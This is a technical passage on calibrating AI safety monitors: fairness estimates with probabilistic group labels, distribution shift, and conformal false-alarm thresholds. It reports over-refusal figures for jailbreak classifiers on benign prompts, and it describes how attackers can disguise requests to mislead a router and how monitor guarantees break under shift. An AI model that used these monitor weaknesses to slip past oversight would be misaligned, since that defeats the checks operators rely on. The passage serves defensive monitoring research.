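Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, combine group probabilities for every case with true groups for a few. They estimate the gap between two groups in two ways. One is the weighted estimate. The other fits a straight line to the outcomes as a function of the group probability p and uses its slope. With many cases,

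weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, g | p)] / Var(g)

slope = true gap + E[Cov(Y, p | g)] / Var(p).

The covariance in the weighted gap is positive if true members have the outcome more often than non-members with the same estimated probability of membership. The covariance in the slope is positive if, within a true group, cases with a higher estimated probability of membership have the outcome more often. If the two covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

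In the infrastructure example, the true gap in the rate of harm is 18 percentage points. The table gives the estimates in points.

| Method | Random errors | Errors that depend on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| Weighted by probability | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Slope | 18.0 | 9.7 |

With random errors, the slope gives the true gap exactly. When the errors depend on harm, both estimates are too low. Harmful infrastructure cases then tend to have low router probabilities, which makes the slope's covariance negative while the other estimate's covariance stays positive. An operator who assumed the true gap lay between the estimates would wrongly place it between 4 and 10 points.

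Reviewers can use a small sample to check whether the router's errors are random or attackers are disguising their requests. If reviewers determine the true type and outcome of 1,500 of the 10,000 high-scoring cases, chosen at random, the sample will contain about 15 infrastructure cases that the router missed. About 3 of them will be harmful if the errors are random and about 12 if attackers are disguising their requests, so 15 cases are enough to tell the difference. A random sample of all traffic would have to be much larger because it would contain far fewer harmful cases.

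Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on predictions of voter turnout in six US states. For each state they used 150,000 voters and gave the method the true race of only 1,500. It estimated the race of the others from their names and addresses. Allowing for sampling error, its ranges always contained the true gap between Black and other voters. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of an earlier method that doesn't use a sample of voters whose race is known. The earlier method's ranges ran from −50 to +50 points, so they didn't show which group was worse off.

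The researchers also used the method to train models with a limit on the gap. These models met the limit on new data in all 12 tests, whereas models trained only on the 1,500 voters whose race was known met it in none. The small sample was therefore more useful for checking the assumptions behind a large set of estimated labels than for training a model by itself.

Attackers can choose their wording to mislead a router, a problem that statistical methods based on voters' names don't face. An operator therefore has to keep drawing new samples, because a covariance that was positive last month may now be negative.

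## When the mix of groups changes

An operator corrects a monitor's scores using past traffic, then applies the same correction to future traffic, whose mix of groups is unknown. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they study one population and want to draw conclusions about another. They usually reweight the original data for each new population. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, showed that a predictor corrected once, using only the original data, can often do as well as reweighting.

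### A small error in every group

The simplest version applies to disjoint groups that together cover all traffic. Group k makes up a share αₖ of the old traffic and βₖ of the new, and the cases within each group stay the same. Let εₖ be the average of f(X) − Y in group k, which is how far its scores are too high on average. The average error over the new traffic is Σ βₖεₖ. If no εₖ exceeds ε in absolute value, then

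|Σ βₖεₖ| ≤ Σ βₖ|εₖ| ≤ ε Σ βₖ = ε,

because the shares add up to one. The operator doesn't need to know the new shares.

A small overall error can grow when the mix of groups changes. If scores are 10 points too high for one group and 10 points too low for another, and each group makes up half the traffic, the overall error is zero. If the first group grows to 90% of the traffic, the overall error becomes 8 points.

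The limit ε also has to apply to the average error within each group. Multiaccuracy is not enough because it allows larger errors in smaller groups. With a tolerance of 0.005, a group with 1% of the traffic can have an average error of 50 points. If that group grows to half the traffic, the overall error can reach about 25 points.

The same arithmetic applies to alarm rates. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) explains that the effect of a new mix depends on how far and in which direction the groups' shares move, and on how much their error rates differ. With two groups, the overall rate changes by the shift in one group's share times the difference between the groups' rates. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 11.5% of benign security conversations. If benign traffic consisted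 only of these two kinds and the security conversations grew from 1% to 10% of it, the false positive rate would rise from 0.8% to 1.8%.

### Weighting old cases to resemble new ones

Populations often differ in ways that a few disjoint groups don't capture. The density ratio describes such differences in general:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

It measures how much more common cases with features x are in the new data. Under covariate shift, where the chance of the outcome given x stays the same, weighting the old cases by w gives the error on the new ones:

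E_new[f(X) − Y] = E_old[w(X)(f(X) − Y)].

Propensity scoring, the standard method in surveys, estimates w by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the training data contains equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a case a probability σ of being old, the case's weight is (1 − σ)/σ, so a case with σ = 0.2 counts four times. The researcher then takes a weighted average of the known outcomes. The researcher has to train a new classifier for each new population.

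Kim and colleagues instead choose in advance a class of functions c that might resemble future density ratios. They correct the predictor on the old data until

|E_old[c(X)(f(X) − Y)]| ≤ α

for every c in the class. This is multiaccuracy with weights that can take values other than 0 and 1. To see why it helps, write w as c + (w − c). Since f and Y both lie between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1, so

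|E_new[f(X) − Y]| ≤ α + E_old|w(X) − c(X)|.

The average error on a new population is therefore at most the tolerance plus the distance from the true density ratio to the closest function in the class. Kim and colleagues instead prove that the predictor's error exceeds that of propensity scoring by at most this amount. They call a predictor "universally adaptable" if it has such a guarantee for every target population.

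### Predicting deaths and votes

In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues used one US health survey of 20,050 adults to estimate 15-year death rates in another survey of 19,738. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on features such as age, income and smoking. They then repeatedly used ridge regression, a form of linear regression, to find patterns in the model's remaining errors and correct them. The correction used no data from the second survey.

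The table gives the errors in percentage points, with positive numbers for estimates that were too high. The last row averages the absolute errors over 12 subgroups defined by sex, age or ethnicity.

| Population | True death rate (%) | Old survey's rate | Propensity scoring | Propensity scoring per subgroup | Random forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6 | 10.1 | 2.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
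| Aged 18–24 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| White | 18.7 | 18.6 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Black | 18.9 | 4.1 | −4.0 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Average over 12 subgroups | | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The corrected forest had the lowest average error, even though propensity scoring used data from the target survey. The correction needs more than a few broad groups because the makeup of a group can change between surveys. The death rate among white adults, for example, was 37.3% in the first survey and 18.7% in the second. Age is a likely reason, since people aged 75 and over made up 14% of the first survey and 7% of the second.

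The correction did not help every subgroup. It made the estimate for people over 75 worse, and its estimate for people aged 18 to 24, whose death rate is low, was still 79% too high. This is a concern for safety monitors because the theorem limits the absolute error, which can still be large relative to a low rate. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, an error of one percentage point is ten times the true rate.

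In the second experiment, which tested more extreme shifts, Kim and colleagues used 31,319 online opt-in interviews to predict whether people had voted in the 2014 US midterm elections. They built artificial target populations by exaggerating the differences between these interviews and 20,000 responses from high-quality surveys. Propensity scoring was nearly unbiased even under extreme shifts, but its estimates varied widely under some of them. The forest corrected with ridge regression had low errors overall. A forest corrected with decision trees did well when a decision tree had generated the shift, but made considerable errors when a logistic model had. The class of functions therefore has to suit the shifts that occur.

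These guarantees cover average scores, but an operator also needs thresholds whose alarm rates hold when the mix changes. *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) proves a similar result for thresholds that depend on a case's features. Applied to benign traffic, the result keeps the false positive rate within α + β of its target, where β is the root-mean-square distance from the density ratio to the closest function in the class. This limit can be loose for a monitor that should rarely raise an alarm. With β = 0.1, a 5% target could become 15%.

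### Group probabilities as weights

If only the mix of types changes, the density ratio has a simple form. Let pₖ(x) be the distribution of features in group k. In the old traffic, the probability that a case with features x belongs to group k is P(k | x) = αₖpₖ(x) / p_old(x), so

w(x) = Σ βₖpₖ(x) / p_old(x) = Σ (βₖ / αₖ) P(k | x).

So the density ratio for any new mix is a sum of the same group probabilities, each weighted by the group's new share divided by its old share. An operator who tests the scores against each of these probabilities prepares for every mix of the known groups, but testing them only against the router's hard labels is not enough.

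Suppose a router labels 1,000 cases "routine". Half are plainly worded and have a 5% chance of being infrastructure, while the other half are ambiguous and have a 35% chance. The scores are 4 points too high for the plain cases and 4 points too low for the ambiguous ones, so the errors average to zero across all 1,000 cases.

Now infrastructure grows from 20% of these cases to 60%. Its share is 3 times what it was, and the share of routine cases is 0.5 times what it was. A plain case therefore gets a weight of 3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.625, and an ambiguous one gets 1.375. With these weights, the scores are 1.5 points too low on average. The operator could have found this fault in the old data by weighting the errors by the probability of infrastructure, which gives an average error of −3 points.

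This test needs accurate probabilities, but a router only estimates them. The router's errors increase the distance between w and the functions tested, much as a proxy's errors widen Bharti and colleagues' bound.

### When the same features mean a different risk

Covariate shift also requires that the chance of harm given the observed features stay fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example of how this can fail. If a cough is the only observed feature, the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia rises during an epidemic, even though the disease causes the same symptoms as before.

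The same failure occurs in the infrastructure example. The corrected scores of 11% for cases labelled "infrastructure" and 2.2% for those labelled "routine" were exactly right for the old traffic, so reweighting the two labels would not reveal an error. When infrastructure grew to half of the high-scoring cases, each label covered half of them, and the corrected scores averaged 6.6%, but the actual rate of harm was 11%. The theorem did not apply, because the rates of harm under the two labels had risen.

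When only the mix of groups changes, the condition holds if the features determine the true type, or if the type adds no information about harm beyond the features. A router's label meets neither requirement here, so an operator can get more protection by correcting scores with features of the conversation's text as well as the label.

### Estimating the new mix without new labels

An operator who knows the new mix can recompute the rates of harm under each label. One who doesn't can estimate the mix from unlabelled traffic, using a method from Lipton and colleagues. Their method estimates how common each outcome is, such as a disease, but the same algebra works for case types. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) notes that a change in group shares calls for weighting by group instead of by outcome.

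Let a be the share of infrastructure cases that the router labels "infrastructure", and b the share of routine cases that it gives the same label. If infrastructure makes up a share β of the new cases, the router applies the label to a share

r = aβ + b(1 − β), which gives β = (r − b) / (a − b).

The operator measures a and b on old cases with known types, and r on the new traffic. For the 90% router, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. If it labels half of the new cases "infrastructure", the estimate is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 50%, which is correct. To update the rates of harm at a high score, the operator must measure all three quantities among high-scoring cases.

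With more than two types, the error rates form a confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of type j that the router labels i. Multiplying this matrix by the new mix gives the new shares of labels, so multiplying those shares by the matrix's inverse recovers the mix. This requires that every type in the new traffic also occurred in the old, and that the router labels each type at the same rates as before. Attackers who learn to disguise their requests break the second condition.

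A weak router makes the estimate unstable because any error in r is divided by a − b, which is small for such a router. The table compares the 90% router with one that labels 55% of each type correctly, both at a true infrastructure share of 10%.

| Error in the estimated share (percentage points) | 90% router | 55% router |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with 2,000 unlabelled cases | 1.1 | 11.1 |
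| Error if b is 2 points higher than assumed | 2.3 | 18 |

More unlabelled traffic reduces the first error but not the second, which requires a better measurement of b. Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error that is proportional to 1/s², where s is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix giving the share of cases with each combination of router label and true type. If the router can't tell two types apart, s is zero. Even with a perfect router, s equals the share of the rarest type, so the guarantee is weak when one type is rare.

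*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a version that uses the router's probabilities instead of its labels. This can work even when every case gets the same label. In the example with 1,000 "routine" cases, the average probability of infrastructure is 31.3% among true infrastructure cases and 17.2% among routine ones. After the mix changes, the average over all cases rises only from 20% to 25.6%. Solving for the new share of infrastructure cases gives (25.6 − 17.2) / (31.3 − 17.2), or about 60%, which is correct. An operator who read the average probability directly as that share would miss most of the change.

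Researchers also use the two-type formula to correct language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it under the name Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the epidemiologists who published it in 1978, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies it to a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in deployed AI agents. As a rough illustration, if such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on its false-alarm rate and exact detection rate. The judge flagged nothing in one set of cases, and the paper argues that this result sets no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

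### Transfer results from 2026

Kim and colleagues' theorem bounds a predictor's average error on a new population. Ye and Li show when calibration within groups also carries over. For example, to keep the error small for long prompts in the new traffic, the correction must include a test of the errors on the old traffic against the density ratio multiplied by an indicator for long prompts. If the scores pass such tests for every group and every plausible density ratio, they stay multicalibrated on the new traffic, apart from an error that grows with the distance between the true ratio and the closest one tested. Ye and Li also extend the bound on average error to data pooled from several sources.

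The guarantee weakens as the shift becomes more extreme. If the new traffic consists entirely of a group that was 1% of the old, the permitted error is 100 times the tolerance. In simulations, Ye and Li found that corrections hardly helped hidden groups when the features defining those groups were unavailable to the corrections. Corrections based on decision trees did better than linear or constant ones on shifts with a complicated structure, so trees may be the safer choice for an operator who can't predict the shift.

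Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, drops the assumption of covariate shift. The result concerns yes-or-no predictions and compares the predictor with every classifier in a chosen class:

error on new cases ≤ multiaccuracy error + discrepancy + λ.

The multiaccuracy error is measured on labelled old cases. The discrepancy is how much more often the predictor disagrees with some classifier in the class on new cases than on old ones, and it can be computed without new labels. λ is the lowest combined error on old and new cases that any single classifier in the class achieves. Earlier bounds used the predictor's whole error on the old data instead of the multiaccuracy error. Training can make the multiaccuracy error small even when no classifier in the class fits the old data well.

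Stavropoulos also allows the learning algorithm to refuse to return a predictor when it detects a shift in the unlabelled data. But λ generally can't be estimated without labels from the new traffic. When a newly published software flaw makes the same questions more dangerous, the unlabelled requests look unchanged. The whole change is in λ, so the discrepancy is zero and nothing triggers a refusal. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly concludes that certifying a separate threshold for each class requires labelled cases from the new traffic if the shift can take any form.

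### Types missing from the old data

Reweighting can't help with a type that was absent from the old traffic. Its old share αₖ is zero, so the ratio βₖ/αₖ is infinite, and there are no old cases to weight. *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024), which applies multiaccuracy to estimates of how much a treatment helps different patients, therefore requires the density ratio to be finite. The error on a new type can be anything up to the maximum of 100 points. If that type makes up 5% of traffic and the average error on the known types is at most 1 point, the overall error can reach 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6 points.

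A type that was merely rare causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose it made up 0.1% of 10,000 labelled cases and grows to half the traffic. Each of its ten cases then gets a weight of 500, and together they carry half the total weight in any average. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, report that such weighting is unbiased in theory but unstable in practice. Shrinking the weights improves stability but introduces bias. The density ratios used as weights also become much harder to estimate when the two populations differ greatly.

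A missing type also distorts the estimate of the mix. Suppose a third type makes up 10% of the new traffic, the other two keep their old proportions, and the 90% router labels half of the new type "infrastructure". The router then gives that label to 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 50% = 21.2% of all cases, and the formula estimates infrastructure's share at 14%, although its true share has fallen from 10% to 9%. An operator who relied on the formula would raise the estimated risk for cases labelled "infrastructure" without knowing how dangerous the new type is. To find that out, someone has to recognise the new type and label cases from it.

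## Conformal thresholds set separately for each group

Even well-corrected scores need a threshold, and the threshold determines the false positive rate (FPR). Conformal methods choose it from held-out benign cases to guarantee the FPR, however the monitor's scores are distributed. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new benign cases is equally likely. Independent draws from a single, unchanging source of traffic are exchangeable.

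### From ranks to a threshold

Suppose an operator has the scores of n benign cases, and one more benign case arrives. If the n + 1 cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The operator sorts the old scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the permitted FPR and the brackets mean rounding up. The new case raises an alarm only if it takes one of the n + 1 − k places above that score. The probability of this is (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1), which is at most α.

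With 2,000 benign cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 1,981st-lowest score, and the probability of a false alarm is 20/2,001. With 99 cases, the threshold is the highest score and the probability is 1/100. With 98 cases, the threshold would have to be the 99th score, which doesn't exist, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 benign cases.

An equivalent rule gives each new case a p-value,

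p = (1 + number of old scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

and raises an alarm if p is at most α. The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a benign case. It is not the probability that the case is benign, which also depends on the base rate and on how harmful cases score.

### How far one threshold can stray

The guarantee averages over possible calibration samples, but an operator draws one sample and may apply the resulting threshold to millions of cases. A threshold set at the highest of 99 benign scores flags more than 1% of benign cases whenever none of the 99 came from the top 1% of benign scores, which happens with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a valid p-value for one prompt gives no guarantee over a whole stream, because every prompt is compared with the same calibration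 sample.

An operator can instead ask for a threshold that keeps the FPR within the limit with 95% confidence. This requires 0.99ⁿ to be at most 5%, so n must be at least 299. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the general minimum as ⌈log δ / log(1 − α)⌉, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Gao's minimum sample sizes for alarm thresholds follow the same formula.

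| FPR limit | Benign cases needed, limit met on average | Benign cases needed, limit met with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the highest benign score, which may be much higher than necessary. Larger samples bring the FPR closer to its target. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) shows that the typical deviation from the target is on the order of √(α(1 − α)/n). For a 1% target, that is about 1 percentage point with 100 cases and 0.3 points with 1,000.

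### A test on email classifiers

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones in *ConformalGuard*, using classifiers that screen emails for phishing and spam. They trained BERT, a small language model, for the task, and prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to estimate the probability of phishing. They set the conformal thresholds on 2,000 legitimate emails and the ordinary ones on a separate validation set, with a target false positive rate of 1% for both.

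| Classifier | Ordinary threshold: FPR / caught | Conformal threshold: FPR / caught |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% / 99.6% | 0.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% / 93.8% | 0.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% / 88.7% | 0.1% / 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds all met the target, but GPT-4o's detection rate fell by a third. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores and Claude only eleven, so their thresholds could move only in large steps. Lowering GPT-4o's threshold by one step would have raised its false positive rate above 1%. Averaging three varying runs of GPT-4o instead gave 105 distinct scores, and a conformal threshold on those averages had a detection rate of 73.2% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

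They also set BERT's threshold on smaller samples. With 100 emails, the standard deviation of the FPR across samples was 0.6 percentage points, as large as the average FPR. With 1,000, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate emails.

The guarantee weakened when the emails came from a different source. When BERT's threshold was set on one collection of legitimate emails, its FPR on a second collection was 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when the threshold was set on emails from that second collection. If the total variation distance between the benign cases in calibration and deployment is ε, the FPR can rise from the target α to α + ε. With a 1% target, a distance of 0.05 would allow an FPR of 6%.

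### Separate thresholds for groups that don't overlap

A threshold set on all benign cases together guarantees only the overall FPR. In the earlier example of routine and infrastructure requests, the overall FPR of 0.97% satisfies a 1% guarantee, even though the FPR for infrastructure requests is 8%.

The simplest remedy is to rank each group's benign cases separately and give each group its own threshold. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. If new benign cases in a group are exchangeable with that group's calibration cases, the group's false positive rate is at most α. This guarantee doesn't depend on each group's share of cases, so it holds however the mix of groups changes, as long as the groups are correctly identified.

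*GridAnchor* (2026) uses this method in a verifier for AI agents that manage energy systems. It sorts the agents' claims into six types, including claims about voltage and storage, and ranks each claim against error-free claims of the same type. The verifier can then compare the resulting p-values across types and flag the most suspicious claims. A p-value measures how unusual a claim is for its type, not how much damage an error would do.

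Every group needs its own minimum number of benign cases. If a group makes up 1% of benign traffic, a random sample must contain about 9,900 benign cases to include 99 from that group, or 29,900 to include 299. Sampling each group directly requires fewer cases. An operator with many groups also needs more confidence in each threshold. With 20 groups and 95% confidence in each, one threshold can be expected to fail. To be 95% sure that all 20 meet a 1% limit, the operator can allow each a 0.25% chance of failure, which takes 597 benign cases per group.

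Finer groups make the shortage of calibration data worse. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) let a model learn which cases have similar score distributions, so that small groups can be calibrated with data from similar ones. This reduced the differences between groups in their experiments, but the method's guarantee still holds only on average over all cases.

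Separate thresholds also don't help if scores shift within a group. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) set a threshold for each of four language models from the model's first-round answers. The thresholds should have covered the correct answer 90% of the time, but coverage for Llama was about 72% after a shift that the paper attributes to conformity.

### Groups that overlap

A long security question belongs to two groups with different thresholds. Using the higher threshold keeps both groups within the limit but misses more attacks. Treating every combination as its own group quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no properties produce 1,024 combinations, which together need over 100,000 benign cases for a 1% limit.

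In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) let each group raise or lower the threshold by its own amount. The threshold for a long security question is then the sum of the amounts for long prompts, security questions and any other groups the question belongs to. Their results are for prediction sets, which contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, but the method applies equally to benign scores.

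To find the amounts, the method minimises a penalty over the benign cases. For a case with score s and threshold t, the penalty is

(1 − α)(s − t) if s is above t, and α(t − s) if it is below.

Raising a single threshold slightly increases the penalty at a rate of α for each score below it and reduces the penalty at a rate of 1 − α for each score above it. The total penalty is lowest when these changes balance, which happens when α times the number of scores below the threshold equals (1 − α) times the number above. The share of scores above the threshold is then α. Changing the amount one group contributes to the threshold moves the thresholds of all its members and of no other cases, so the same balance holds within every group, even if the groups overlap.

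This balance holds for the cases in the fit, so Gibbs and colleagues extend it to a new case by including that case in the fit. The operator provisionally treats the new case as benign, and the monitor raises an alarm if the case's score exceeds the threshold fitted for it. If the case really is benign, it is exchangeable with the rest, and its chance of a false alarm is at most α in every listed group. The operator has to update the fit for each new case, but a shortcut makes this much faster than refitting from scratch.

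Leaving the new case out of the fit is simpler, but in simulations such fits fell notably short of their target when the number of adjustable parameters was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration cases.

The method can also be too cautious. If scores vary continuously, a group's FPR is at least

α − (number of groups) / [(n + 1) × group's share].

With ten groups and 10,000 benign cases, the second term is 0.2 percentage points for a group with half the traffic and 10 points for a group with 1% of it. With a 1% target, the small group's threshold could therefore be so high that the monitor hardly ever flags a case from that group. A randomised version gives every group an FPR of exactly α, but it can give two identical cases different verdicts.

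The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. An operator who lists long prompts and security questions has no guarantee for long security questions unless that combination is listed too. The operator also can't solve this by listing every possible prompt. Gibbs and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual case from finite data without further assumptions.

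Replacing the groups with functions that resemble possible density ratios lets the same fit protect against a known class of shifts. The FPR then stays within α for any new traffic whose density ratio is a non-negative weighted sum of these functions, as long as benign cases with the same features still have the same distribution of scores. By contrast, methods such as *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) weight the calibration cases to match one particular new mix.

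Gibbs and colleagues tested their method on predictions of violent crime rates in US communities. They used 650 communities for calibration and aimed for ranges that contained the true rate 90% of the time. An ordinary conformal threshold reached 90% overall, but not when they weighted communities by the share of each of four racial groups. Their method reached 90% under all four weightings. It also improved results for communities where one group's share was especially high, although they had not specified these communities as groups.

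### What misrouting does to a group's rate

These guarantees assume that the monitor knows each case's groups. Suppose an operator sets separate 1% thresholds for routine and infrastructure requests, using benign cases whose true types reviewers have checked. In deployment, a router sends 10% of benign infrastructure cases to the routine threshold. Infrastructure cases tend to score higher, so 12% of those misrouted cases raise an alarm. The FPR for benign infrastructure cases is then

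0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%,

more than twice the limit. The misrouted tenth causes over half of the false alarms.

The operator could instead calibrate on the router's own labels. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) proves a parallel result for outcome labels that may be wrong. The standard method guarantees its rate for the observed labels, but not necessarily for the true ones. The same reasoning applies to groups. A new benign case that the router labels "infrastructure" is exchangeable with earlier benign cases it gave that label, including any it mislabelled, so the guarantee covers benign cases with that label.

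The false-alarm rate for a true type can be higher than before. Suppose the 90% router sorts 9,000 benign routine cases and 1,000 benign infrastructure cases. Its "infrastructure" label covers 900 of each type, so the 1% threshold for that label allows 18 false alarms. Suppose all 18 fall on the infrastructure cases, which score higher. The "routine" label covers 8,100 routine cases and 100 infrastructure cases, so its threshold allows 82 false alarms. If 12 of those fall on infrastructure cases, that type has 30 false alarms in 1,000 cases, a rate of 3%.

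| Benign cases | Number | False alarms | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "infrastructure" | 1,800 | 18 | 1.0% |
| Labelled "routine" | 8,200 | 82 | 1.0% |
| Truly infrastructure | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Truly routine | 9,000 | 70 | 0.8% |

Both labels meet the limit exactly, but the FPR for true infrastructure cases is 3.0%, compared with 2.1% when thresholds are set on true types. The 900 low-scoring routine cases labeled "infrastructure" lower that label's threshold, so more of the true infrastructure cases with the same label trigger false alarms.

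Calibrating on assigned labels also removes the protection against a changing mix of cases. If infrastructure grows to half of the benign traffic and nothing else changes, the "infrastructure" label covers nine infrastructure cases for every routine one. The FPR rises from 1.0% to 1.8% for cases labeled "infrastructure" and to 2.0% for those labeled "routine".

### Fractional membership

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) uses probabilities of group membership instead of hard labels. The method is fitted once for all later cases, by minimising the same penalty as the method for overlapping groups. A case with a 30% chance of being infrastructure gets 30% of the infrastructure amount.

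With enough calibration data, the FPR in every true group approaches α, even though nobody knows which cases belong to it. This holds only if the membership probabilities are correct and the information used to estimate them includes everything about a case that affects its score. If that information is incomplete, cases with the same probability could still score differently depending on their true group.

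The router in the table fails the second requirement. Its labels give only two probabilities of infrastructure, 50% and 1.2%, so the method can only set one threshold per label, and it sets the same two as before. Weighted by these probabilities, the estimated false alarms among infrastructure cases come to 0.5 × 18 + 0.012 × 82, or about 10 in 1,000. This estimate matches the target, but the true FPR is 3.0%.

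The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With 95% confidence, a true group's FPR differs from α by at most an amount that includes the term

(1 − α) × √(2 ln 80 / n) / group's share,

for α below one half. For a group with 10% of benign traffic and a target of 1%, this term alone is 29 percentage points with 10,000 benign cases. Reducing it to half a point would take about 34 million. Actual errors are usually far smaller than such a worst-case bound, but the operator then has to rely on tests, not on the theorem. A second version refits for each new case and has a much smaller error bound, though only on average over calibration samples.

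Bairaktari and colleagues tested the method on comments from online articles, using a language model to detect toxic content. They defined 16 overlapping groups by whether a comment was toxic and which demographic attributes it mentioned. With more than 500 calibration comments per group on average, their method came closest to the target rate across groups. With 250, a simpler method that used one threshold for toxic comments and another for non-toxic comments did better. In a second test, their method predicted incomes in 31 US states without using the state as an input, and again had the smallest average deviation from the target rate.

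### Five safety classifiers tested on paraphrases

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026 workshop) treats each prompt as its own group, with its own threshold. It assumes that benign paraphrases of the same prompt are exchangeable to a classifier, so that no wording is more likely than another to get the highest score.

Punjabi tested five production classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) on 150 benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two test sets designed to reveal needless refusals. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of benign paraphrases. These prompts are harder than ordinary traffic, so the figures don't measure how often the classifiers reject everyday requests.

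The per-prompt thresholds reduced the FPR on benign prompts to 11–23%. They also reduced detection on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of the requests, but the other four classifiers caught only 10–14%, no more than random flagging would catch at a similar FPR. The high detection rates at the default thresholds had therefore depended on flagging anything that looked suspicious.

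Such small groups also limit how low an FPR the threshold can guarantee. With nine paraphrases, the lowest is 10%, and guaranteeing 1% would require the classifier to score 99 paraphrases of every prompt.

### Monitoring a conversation as it unfolds

A monitor that checks a conversation repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set one threshold, λ, for the whole sequence. After each step, a separate model, the verifier, estimates how likely the output so far is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below λ, and a safe sequence counts as a false alarm if this happens at any step.

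They choose λ by conformal risk control, which extends conformal thresholds to other measures of error. It takes the largest λ that satisfies

(F + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of safe calibration sequences, F is how many of them λ would flag, and ε is the permitted false-alarm rate. This amounts to ranking the sequences by their lowest safety estimate and applying the usual conformal rule. With 200 safe sequences and a limit of 5%, λ may flag nine of them. A stricter version calculates an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate and keeps that below ε, so that the rate holds for all but a small fraction of calibration samples.

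The researchers tested both versions on maths solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, and on two collections of harmful exchanges. The conformal version met its limit on average, as guaranteed, and the stricter version met it with the required confidence. Both flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than a more complex method that trains a separate model for each step, although that method caught more wrong solutions.

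The monitors' detection rate depended on the verifier. On FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained to spot harm token by token, they caught nearly all harmful outputs. With Llama Guard as the verifier, they caught fewer than 80% of harmful outputs in conversations where people tried to provoke them. On Mistral's maths solutions, at a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using a dedicated verifier caught over 90% of the errors, while those using the model's own token probabilities caught about half.

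The guarantee holds on average over all types of sequence. If deployed conversations are longer than the calibration ones, the monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm, and the false alarm rate can exceed the limit. An operator could set λ separately for short and long conversations, but only if it is clear at the start whether a conversation will be short or long.

### Missed harm

None of these limits on the FPR requires a monitor to catch anything. Equalising the FPR can also lower detection in the group where harm matters most.

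Suppose scores for benign routine requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for benign infrastructure requests follow the same curve centred on 1.15. Scores for harmful requests of both types are centred on 3.5.

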